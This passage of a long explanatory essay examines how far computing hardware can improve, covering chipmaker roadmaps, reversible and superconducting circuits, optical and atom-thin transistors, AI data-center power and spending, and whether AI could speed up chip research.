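| Intel 18A-P | In trial production | Faster and more efficient version of 18A |
| TSMC A16 | Volume production planned for 2027 | Power wiring on the back |
| TSMC A14 | Planned for 2028 | Second-generation gate-all-around transistors |
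| Intel 14A | Planned for 2028 | Second-generation transistors and back wiring |
| TSMC A13 and A12 | Planned for 2029 | A13 is 6% smaller than A14; A12 adds power wiring on the back |

N2 still brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to 蘇's *台積財報速評* (2026). Intel plans trial production of 14A in 2027, and its chief executive has committed to volume production in 2028, according to Shilov's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026). Dates like these often slip. TSMC now lists A16 under 2027 instead of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), though the company says the process will be ready this year and that the timing depends on customers.

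Moving the power wires to the back of the chip leaves more room for signal wires on the front. It also allows thicker power wires with less resistance, so less energy turns into heat on the way to the transistors.

The gains from each generation are now modest. TSMC expects A14 to use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed and to fit over 20% more logic into the same area. A14 would follow about three years after N2, which entered production in late 2025. Intel expects 14A to use 25% to 35% less power than 18A, according to 快科技's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026).

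A 30% cut in power over three years raises efficiency by a factor of 1.43, or about 13% a year. The rest of the 40% annual efficiency gain in AI chips has to come from better designs and from buyers moving to newer processes faster than chipmakers introduce them. With manufacturing gains alone, a 200-fold improvement would take about 45 years instead of 16. Density is growing even more slowly, by 20% to 23% every three years, which doubles it about once a decade.

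Finer printing could help make chips denser. Chipmakers now print their smallest features with extreme ultraviolet light, and new "High-NA" machines collect that light over a wider angle (a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33). This shrinks the smallest detail they can print from 13 nanometers to 8. Intel (2026) already makes some of its Panther Lake laptop chips in volume with these machines. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

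A later step is to stack the two types of CMOS transistor one on top of the other, instead of side by side, to form a complementary FET. In principle this could nearly halve the area of a circuit, but neither company has announced a production date. In 2022 Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops techniques years before manufacturers adopt them, published a research roadmap with stacked transistors arriving around 2032 and channels only a few atoms thick around 2036. No manufacturer has committed to this roadmap.

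Chipmakers are also putting more silicon into each package. A machine can print at most about 850 square millimeters at once, slightly more than the area of an H100. TSMC (2026) now produces packages 5.5 times that size and plans one 14 times that size for 2028, with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. A package 40 times that size, covering most of a wafer, should follow in 2029. TSMC also plans to stack one A14 chip directly on another that year, with 1.8 times the connection density of stacked N2 chips. Intel's 18A-PT, designed for the bottom chip in a stack, offers about nine times its predecessor's bandwidth per unit of area, according to Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025).

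Larger packages and stacks shorten the distance to memory, which saves time and energy. But a processor with 14 times the area uses roughly 14 times the power if the transistors are no better, and heat from the lower chips in a stack has to escape through the ones above. Stacking can therefore keep Moore's law going for the number of transistors in a package, but it improves efficiency much less.

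### A forecast that graphics chips would level off

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also built a model of when graphics processors, the chips now used for most AI, would stop getting faster. They used data on 1,948 processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that two variables predicted speed almost as well as six:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit FLOP/s on ordinary circuits, excluding the special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Process size is the number of nanometers in the name of the manufacturing process. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale). Doubling the number of cores raises speed by about 89%, and halving the process size raises it by another 32%.

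They extended the trends in process size and core count until each reached a limit. In most of their simulations, process size stops shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nanometers. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores are about as simple as any in the data (the simplest had 600,000 transistors). The median date was 2030 for the size limit and 2033 for the core limit. After that, speed levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s, starting between 2027 and 2035.

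Chips have already entered that range. AMD's MI300X (2023) has a peak of 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 (2025) has a peak of 1.05 × 10^14. The top of the range is about six times the MI300X's peak, so neither the predicted ceiling nor the predicted dates have been tested yet.

Progress in single chips shows some signs of slowing. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090 of 2022, which would mean a doubling time of more than six years, compared with 2.7 years for top processors in the model. The MI300X did better by combining eight processor chips stacked on four others. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu noted that their model leaves out three-dimensional designs. It also leaves out the special circuits that produced most of the recent gains in AI, so a plateau in 32-bit speed wouldn't necessarily mean a plateau in AI computing.

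The size limit has a more basic problem, because process names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew this but used the names anyway, having found that they had shrunk in step with the smallest part of a transistor. N2 is already nominally a 2-nanometer process, and A14 will be a 1.4-nanometer one, well inside their range for the limit. Yet A14's gates will still be tens of nanometers apart, and TSMC expects it to fit in over 20% more logic than N2. The names could reach 0.7 nanometers in the 2030s without the transistors approaching the size of an atom.

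## What could replace today's chips?

At 64-bit precision, conventional silicon could become at most about 350 times as efficient as LineShine. A machine a thousand times as fast as LineShine that draws no more power therefore needs a different kind of chip. Superconducting circuits avoid electrical resistance, and optical circuits do arithmetic without charging wires. Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or sheets a few atoms thick can be shorter than silicon ones before they leak too much current. Reversible circuits avoid the heat of erasing bits, so they are the only one of these options that gets around the Landauer limit.

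### A gate that loses nothing

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the four possible input pairs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information. The output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 bits. A circuit that then discards the inputs loses 1.19 bits, and at room temperature it must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

In a reversible computation, each output could have come from only one input, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, who worked together at MIT around 1980, designed gates with this property. Toffoli's gate has three inputs, and it leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1.

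| Input (a, b, c) | Output (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, so by Landauer's argument the step need not release any heat. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. If c starts at 1, the third output is the opposite of a AND b, and engineers can build any logic circuit from gates that compute this second function.

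However, a and b come out along with the answer, so a long program leaves behind a huge number of extra bits. Erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer concluded that reversible computing was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid erasing them. The computer runs the program forward, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the program backward, which returns all the leftover bits to their starting values.

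This takes about twice as long and still needs enough memory to hold all the leftovers at the halfway point. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by doing more work. Suppose a program has 1,024 equal stages and the computer saves a snapshot of its memory after each one. With room for all 1,024 snapshots, it does twice the work of an ordinary program. With room for 63, it has to undo some early and recreate them later, which takes 3.9 times the work. With room for only 11, it does 58 times the work.

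Physical noise also prevents a reversible computer from running without using energy. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of hard balls on a frictionless table, whose collisions would carry out the logic. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) recounts Bennett's calculation that the gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would randomize the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. A real machine has to correct such errors, which takes energy because it means erasing the information about what went wrong.

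### Why running slower saves energy

Reversible gates save almost no energy if the chip switches them in the ordinary way. An ordinary chip sets a wire to 1 by connecting it to a fixed voltage V, which turns ½CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. Setting the wire back to 0 turns another ½CV² into heat.

A chip can instead raise the voltage gradually. Delivering a charge of CV over a time t takes a steady current of CV/t. A current I heats a resistance R at a rate of I²R, so the heat is

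(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t.

Charging a circuit twice as slowly halves the heat, a technique engineers call adiabatic switching. A voltage ramp lasting time t wastes less energy than ordinary charging by a factor of t/2RC, where RC is the circuit's resistance times its capacitance, so a ramp that lasts 20 times RC wastes a tenth as much. Halving the clock speed cuts such a chip's power to a quarter, as FirstPrinciples notes, because each operation uses half the energy and the chip does half as many per second.

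The chip gets the rest of the energy back when it lowers the voltage again, and this step requires reversible logic. To lower a wire's voltage gradually, the circuit must connect the wire to a ramp that starts at the wire's current voltage. Another part of the circuit must therefore still hold enough information to show whether the wire is at 0 or 1. Otherwise the two voltages may not match, and the energy turns to heat. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) calls this "sparking".

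A chip can't save more and more energy by running ever more slowly, because its transistors leak the whole time. If a transistor's resistance is r times higher when it is off than when it is on, the heat from one ramp, including leakage, is roughly

E = CV² × (RC/t + t/(r × RC)).

This is smallest when t = RC√r, which reduces the loss by a factor of √r/4 compared with ordinary charging. A thousandfold reduction requires r to be 16 million and each ramp to last 4,000 times RC. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (Frank and Shukla, 2021) reports the same pattern. Making a circuit N times as efficient requires switching it N times more slowly and making the ratio of leakage time to switching time N² times higher.

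If RC is a trillionth of a second, each of these ramps takes 4 billionths of a second. The circuit design by Frank and colleagues needs eight ramps per clock cycle, so its clock would run at about 31 million cycles a second, one-fiftieth the speed of LineShine's. To be a thousand times as fast as LineShine, such a machine would need about 50,000 times as many cores, or 690 billion. The design also uses four wires for each bit, and leakage during the rest of the cycle would reduce the saving.

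### The chips so far

Michael Frank has spent much of his career on this problem. In 1995 he joined a group at MIT that built the first reversible processors, small test chips such as Tick and Pendulum. Funding then dried up because ordinary chips were improving so quickly, and Frank left the field for a while and opened an internet café. He later started a new group at Sandia National Laboratories.

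Savings in real circuits have been much smaller than a thousandfold. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) cites simulations in which adiabatic circuits used about a tenth of the usual energy, and measurements in which a similar design used a fifth. Slower circuits save more energy. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2021) reported a simulation of a simple circuit with old 180-nanometer transistors, running at one million cycles a second. Each transistor used 6.9 × 10^-18 joules per cycle, about a fifteenth of what a switch in a modern chip uses but still 2,400 times the Landauer limit.

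Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that Hannah Earley co-founded in 2021. Its first test chip, Ice River, contains simple reversible circuits and a resonator, a power supply whose voltage swings like a pendulum. Vaire made the chip with an older 22-nanometer process, and it processes data at 500 million clock cycles a second. An ordinary circuit would use 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River to charge a set of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to add numbers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*.

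The saving for addition was 29%, which matches the "around 30 percent" in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Simulations had predicted 50%, according to Clarke in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Frank told Science News that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with this kind of on-chip power supply. An earlier test chip, described in *Energy-Efficient GHz-Class Charge-Recovery Logic*, had already recycled energy with on-chip coils, recovering 60% of its charge at 850 million ticks a second.

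Ice River's saving, a factor of 1.41, is about what AI chips gain in efficiency every year. Vaire hopes for a factor of 4,000, but that is "probably 10 or 15 years out", according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). To get there in 15 years, Vaire would have to improve on Ice River by 70% a year. The company plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, but in April 2026 its chips were still only meant to prove the concept, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Ice River shows that the method works at a useful speed, but its saving is too small to provide much evidence on whether a thousandfold saving is possible.

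### Hanson's argument

In *Slowing Computer Gains*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that reversible computing would let progress continue, but more slowly. Today, when gates become smaller and cheaper, a chip can have more of them and do more work. With reversible gates, designers would have to use part of each improvement to run the gates more slowly, leaving only the rest for more operations.

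This is easy to check. Suppose a chip has N gates, each of which performs f operations a second. An adiabatic gate uses energy in proportion to its speed, say a × f per operation. The chip's power is then P = N × f × af = aNf², and its total speed is

N × f = √(NP/a).

If power and gate design stay fixed, total speed grows only with the square root of the number of gates. A chip with 100 times as many gates would have to run each one at a tenth of its old speed, so it would do ten times as much work. Hanson is right that the improvement has to be divided, and here it divides evenly, with a factor of ten going to slower gates and a factor of ten to more work. An ordinary chip already at its minimum energy per operation would gain nothing from the extra gates, because it couldn't power them.

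The same square root applies to cost. Energy cost per operation rises in proportion to the gate's speed, f, while hardware cost per operation falls in proportion to 1/f, because a faster gate performs more operations over its lifetime. Their total is lowest at the speed where the two are equal. If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper and the speed is adjusted to the new minimum, the total cost per operation falls only tenfold.

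So a thousandfold gain at constant power requires a million times as many gates. If the number of gates per dollar doubled every two years, the gain would take 40 years instead of 20. If it doubled only once a decade, which is about how fast TSMC's chips are becoming denser, the gain would take 200 years. Lower capacitance or resistance would help by reducing a. If a halved every time N doubled, total speed would double too.

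Hanson doubted that three changes (reversibility, parallel programming and stacked chips) would together slow useful gains by more than a factor of four over 50 years. The calculation gives a factor of two for reversibility alone, which is consistent with his estimate if hardware keeps getting cheaper at the old rate. He expected ordinary chips to reach the Landauer limit around 2035, which now looks decades too early. But they may reach the practical limits of CMOS around 2040, and designers would then face the same choice.

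Frank is more optimistic. He argues that the energy used by an ordinary operation can't fall below a fixed minimum, while nothing obvious stops hardware from becoming cheaper forever. The advantage of reversible computers would then eventually grow without limit. He may be right, but because of the square root, hardware prices would have to fall very far first.

The same formula appears in Earley's work on how much computing can fit into a region of space. The region's volume limits the number of gates, and its surface area limits the power, because all heat has to leave through the surface. Total speed therefore grows as √(area × volume) for reversible computers and only as the area for ordinary ones. Making both machines 100 times wider increases the reversible computer's advantage tenfold. Earley argues that no design can scale better than this under known physics. If she is right, better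 devices can lower a, but Hanson's division of gains will not change.

### Superconducting circuits

Some metals become superconductors when they are cold enough, which means they lose all electrical resistance. A current can circulate indefinitely in a superconducting loop, so the loop can store a bit. Superconducting logic switches that bit within a few trillionths of a second using Josephson junctions, which are pairs of superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. In 2020 Japanese researchers ran a 4-bit superconducting processor at 32 billion ticks a second, about 20 times LineShine's clock speed. Superconducting chips are therefore the best hope among these candidates for problems whose steps must run one at a time.

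They also use very little energy, not counting what it takes to cool them. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips at -269°C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at that temperature, each flip takes about 2 × 10^-22 joules, a millionth of what a similar operation takes in today's chips.

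Cooling cancels most of this advantage. Real refrigerators need several hundred to a thousand joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. At a thousand joules, the memory bit's advantage falls from a millionfold to a thousandfold. That is still a large gain, but it is for a single bit, not a processor.

The advantage is smaller in processors. In 2020 a team at Yokohama National University built MANA, a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions. Its signals change gradually to save energy, and each junction used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch. The team estimated that, with cooling included, its circuits were about 80 times as efficient as ordinary chips of the time.

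Size is the other big obstacle. Nvidia's Rubin has about 17 million times as many transistors as MANA has junctions. Junctions and the loops around them are much larger than transistors, and superconducting memory is far less dense than ordinary memory. Reversible logic could reduce the heat further, and two of the five reversible technologies that Frank and Shukla describe are superconducting. A thousandfold gain after accounting for cooling is therefore possible, but engineers would first have to learn to make superconducting chips with billions of junctions.

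### Computing with light

Light can carry data without charging a wire, and it can also do arithmetic. An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness of beams and sends them through a grid of devices that split and recombine them. A grid with n inputs and n outputs performs n² multiplications as the light passes through. The chip converts only n numbers into light and n results back into electrical signals, so the conversion energy per multiplication falls as the grid grows.

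In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran real neural networks. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws about 80 watts. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half of what an H100 achieves at its peak. The operations are also simpler than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, because the processor groups numbers into blocks that share an exponent.

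Light won't replace general processors, mainly because they need high precision, which is hard to get from light. Photons arrive at random, so a beam of N photons has a relative error of about 1/√N. Measuring brightness to b bits therefore takes about 2^(2b) photons. For 8 bits, that is 65,536 photons, or 8 × 10^-15 joules of infrared light. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, and reading them all from a beam's brightness would take about 10^13 joules, as much as a small atomic bomb releases. Designers can split long numbers into short pieces, but then they need many more multiplications.

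Ordinary logic is also hard to build with light. Beams of light pass through one another without effect, so one beam can't easily switch another on and off the way a transistor switches current. Optical parts also can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light, which is hundreds of nanometers even inside silicon. Light is more promising for links between chips, where it could reduce memory and communication delays.

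### Nanotubes and atom-thin sheets

The most direct way to replace silicon is to make the same kind of transistor from another material. Two candidates are carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tubes about a nanometer wide, and molybdenum disulfide, which forms sheets three atoms thick. In such a thin channel, no part of the current is far from the gate, so the gate can shut it off even when the transistor is very short.

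In 2019 a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, which could switch about a million times a second. About a third of nanotubes normally behave like metal wires and can't be switched off. Ordinarily, no more than one in 100 million of a chip's nanotubes could be metallic, but the team found a way to design circuits that work with one in 10,000. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors, but it ran at only thousands of clock cycles a second. Both kinds of chip also need better electrical contacts, because current doesn't flow easily from a metal wire into such a small channel.

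Even perfect versions would probably fall well short of a thousandfold gain in ordinary circuits. Frank estimates that a transistor's gate needs at least 1 electronvolt to work reliably despite thermal noise. Real circuits need about 500 electronvolts, because their transistors must be wider and each must drive wires and several other gates. The industry's roadmap ends at around 5,000 electronvolts, so a better material might cut the energy by another factor of ten.

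These materials could matter more in reversible circuits, where leakage limits the savings. In 2011, researchers in Switzerland made a molybdenum disulfide transistor that carried 100 million times as much current when on as when off. By the leakage formula above, that ratio would allow a 2,500-fold saving, with ramps that last 10,000 times RC. So a thousandfold gain in general computing at constant power seems physically possible with reversible circuits, whether semiconducting or superconducting. Semiconducting circuits would need enormous numbers of slow, extremely cheap gates to achieve it.

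## Would money, energy and research effort hold out?

Even without better chips, an owner can make a computer faster by buying more chips and the electricity to run them. AI companies are doing this on a scale that scientific computing never approached. According to Epoch AI, sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and now grow about 2.5-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that this slowdown could be due to chance.

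Better chips account for only part of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI machines at 16-bit precision also grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019. The number of chips in each machine grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Machines with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 the company xAI had one with 200,000.

### The largest sites

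Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2, the Memphis site with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, can draw 1,246 megawatts. That is 30 times LineShine's power. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 50%, which would bring the total to 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. To get power quickly, the owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. In August the site was smaller, at 946 megawatts, and had cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is about $38 billion per gigawatt.

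Larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Meta's Hyperion should draw less power, 1,632 megawatts, but have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. About 80% of the ranking's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

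Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and capacity 3.3-fold, so capacity per unit of power has grown 1.43-fold. That is close to the 40% a year by which AI chips have become more efficient, so most of the growth in capacity at the largest sites came from using more electricity.

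The power record seems unlikely to keep doubling every ten months for even two more years. At that pace, it would rise from Colossus 2's level to more than 4 gigawatts by mid-2028, nearly twice what Microsoft plans in Wisconsin. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a site that could open by then would probably be under construction already.

An AI data center isn't necessarily one computer. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and the owner may divide the chips among many users.

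### Spending can't outgrow the economy forever

Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world GDP, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. The US figure is partly an inference because official statistics don't separate AI hardware from other computers. Epoch AI attributed all computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend to AI.

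Growth in the amount of new computing power has three parts: how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast its share of the economy rises and how fast the economy grows. With price-performance rising 49% a year and the world economy growing about 3%, the share must be rising by about 63% a year:

1.49 × 1.63 × 1.03 = 2.5

If spending starts at 1% of the economy and its share rises by 63% a year, it reaches 10% in under five years and 100% in under ten. The share has to level off well before then, and after that spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Computing power would then grow 53% a year instead of 150%, or 3% if chips also stopped getting cheaper.

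The biggest buyers are already close to spending all the cash their businesses generate. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow for a while. But once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

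If the economy grew 3% a year, it would be 19 times as large in a century. If computing's share of the economy also rose tenfold, to about 10%, spending on computing would rise 190-fold. Larger budgets could therefore add a little over two orders of magnitude to the world's total computing power.

A single installation has more room to grow, because one buyer could take a larger share of the chips. AI already uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, several hundred times as much as LineShine.

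### A budget for one machine

Conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient before they reach the practical limits of CMOS. A machine with such chips and 100 times LineShine's power would be

200 × 100 = 20,000

times as fast. (The rougher estimate for 64-bit arithmetic was 350, so 200 is the more cautious choice.)

The chips would draw 4.2 gigawatts and the whole site between 5 and 6.3 gigawatts, about the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. That is a lot of power for one site, but the chips would use only 0.12% of the world's electricity. The machine would be well past the thousandfold yardstick, but it would have to be 50 times as powerful to reach the millionfold one.

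| Power for the chips | For comparison | Speed with 200 times LineShine's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 42 megawatts | LineShine | 200 times LineShine's |
| 210 megawatts | A sixth of Colossus 2 | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 gigawatts | Colossus 2 | 5,900 times |
| 2.26 gigawatts | Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 | 11,000 times |
| 4.2 gigawatts | Nearly twice Fairwater Wisconsin | 20,000 times |
| 210 gigawatts | 6% of the world's electricity | 1 million times |
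| 210,000 terawatts | 1.2 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 trillion times |

At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, the 20,000-fold machine would cost about $160 billion. Electricity for its chips would cost $2.6 billion a year at $70 per megawatt-hour, so the hardware would cost far more than the power even if the machine lasted ten years. The millionfold machine would cost about $8 trillion. Spread over a decade, that is less than 0.8% of world output a year, slightly less than is spent on AI now.

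Those prices assume that a gigawatt's worth of chips will cost what it does today, which is the weakest assumption in the budget. If each operation takes a 200th of the energy, a watt can power 200 times as many operations, but the owner also has to buy the circuits that perform them. If the hardware for each operation became only ten times cheaper, a gigawatt's worth would cost 20 times as much as now. The 20,000-fold machine would then cost $3.2 trillion, and the millionfold machine about $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. So a millionfold machine made of silicon needs chips that are much cheaper as well as much more efficient.

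### Fewer and more expensive factories

A factory for the most advanced chips cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs more than $20 billion today, a rise of about 8% a year after inflation. In 2025, TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research center.

Chips have become cheaper even as factories have become more expensive, because each new factory makes far more transistors than the last. But companies have to sell enough chips to pay for the factory. If spending on chips grew by 3% a year and the cost of a factory kept rising by 8% a year, then in a little over 60 years an industry that can now support 20 such factories could support only one.

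The number of companies making chips with the most advanced processes of the day has already fallen from more than 20 in the early 2000s to three, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines they use. In memory, two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for about 70% of the world's DRAM, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and they also dominate the fast memory that AI chips need.

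A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips, and replacing the factories would take years. Over a century, this is more likely to cause a delay than a permanent halt, because other countries would have strong reasons to rebuild the industry.

A shortage of skilled workers is another possible bottleneck. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, concluded that it would probably keep the world's cumulative AI computing below 10^36 operations by 2034. That limit is very loose, since if the present stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, cumulative computing by 2034 would be less than a hundredth of that.

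### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For chips, the growth rate given by Moore's law is about 35% a year, and it stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the average wage of highly skilled workers. This gives an "effective" number, because part of the money goes to laboratories and equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 it rose 18-fold. Since growth didn't speed up, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

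If this continued, sustaining Moore's law would take about 830 times as many researchers after another century. An industry with 100,000 researchers would need 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes the same pattern in many other fields, and Nintil cites a later study that applied the method outside the United States with a similar result.

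Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Moore's law had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips some 33 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. Measured by density added, each researcher now contributes nearly two million times as much as one did in 1971. This is a good objection to the word, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because each yardstick is a certain number of doublings away and the forecast depends on how many people each doubling takes.

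Chip companies spent some of this money on faster clocks, lower power use and new products rather than density, and competitors often repeated one another's secret work. If these other goals and the duplicated work took up a growing share of budgets, the 18-fold figure is too high. Measuring only density also leaves out much of what researchers achieved, such as the special circuits that made AI chips so fast.

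The same figures can look encouraging. Research effort growing by 7% a year doubles about every ten years, and density doubled five times in ten years, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of density.

### Could AI do the research?

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change the world, also put the ratio at about five, using computing per dollar instead of density. They argue that AI could eventually do all the thinking that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would then run more of these AI systems, which would design still better chips.

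This loop fades if the ratio is below one. At a ratio of one half, doubling the research effort brings only half a doubling of computing per dollar, a gain of 41%. A fixed budget can then run 41% more AI researchers, whose work brings a smaller gain, and so on until progress nearly stops. If the ratio is above one, each round brings a larger gain than the one before, and at five the loop would speed up very quickly. A ratio of five has so far produced only steady growth because better chips don't increase the number of human researchers.

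Davidson and colleagues give a 65% chance that better chip technology alone would sustain accelerating progress once AI did all the research. They also describe a second feedback loop, in which robots build the chip factories, mine the materials and make more robots. They give this loop an 80% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, because twice as many robots could build new ones twice as fast. As evidence that rapid doubling is physically possible, they note that a fruit fly population, brains included, could double in about a day. Their probabilities exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

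The ratio of five is probably too high for AI, because it covers all the industry's research spending, including test factories and instruments, while AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking accounts for half of the effect, doubling it alone gives 2.5 doublings, which is still enough for acceleration. But this assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the supply of test wafers would soon limit progress, even with a million AI researchers.

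An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over several months, so a researcher who changes an early step may not see the effect on a working chip for months. Specialists also pass on much of their knowledge to one another without writing it down, which makes it hard to train AI on. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, and new factories take several years. For basic changes in how chips are made, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* gives a secondhand figure of about 15 years from research to production, and extreme ultraviolet printing arrived many years late. AI might shorten all of these delays, but doing so would require some building and testing.

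*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* raises a historical objection. Chipmakers have used their own improving chips to design the next ones for decades, and the industry grew quickly but never explosively. This shows that partial automation isn't enough for explosive growth. Amdahl's law also limits the speedup here. If people still do a tenth of the work, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast the computers are. The objection is much weaker against AI that does every part of the job.

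AI has already helped design chips. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the parts of several generations of its AI chips. Igor Markov, who wrote the review of computing limits, disputes that AlphaChip beats ordinary design software. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

By the end of 2026, progress in the hardware itself had still not clearly accelerated. The price-performance of AI chips has risen no faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2016, and TSMC plans only modest gains in density through 2029. This is weak evidence about the future, because the factories opening by 2029 rely mostly on research done before AI could contribute much.

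AI research would mainly affect how soon conventional chips approach their limit. A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings, so if each doubling of research effort yields five, the effort would have to grow less than threefold. Progress would get harder near the limit, but human researchers could plausibly get most of the way there in a few decades. AI could make a bigger difference to reversible circuits and other technologies that have lacked money and people.

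### Forethought's ceilings

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far hardware could improve before physics stopped it.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the present kind | 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain is right |
| Better chips of any irreversible kind | 6 in total | Each 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits at the Landauer limit |
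| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | AI takes 100 times its share of electricity, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| More chips, powered from space | 9 more | Solar collectors capture the Sun's whole output |

The figure of 6 orders of magnitude is too high for ordinary logic. Forethought assumes that each operation erases only about 10 bits. Eight are lost because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, and about two more are lost in the steps between. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier might switch about 1,200 times per operation, by the same rule that gives 300 for a 4-bit one. If each switch erased a bit, the room for improvement over Forethought's baseline of 10^13 operations per joule would be 4.5 orders of magnitude. Reaching 6 would require a multiplier whose internal steps were almost all reversible, and building one is much of the difficulty of reversible computing.

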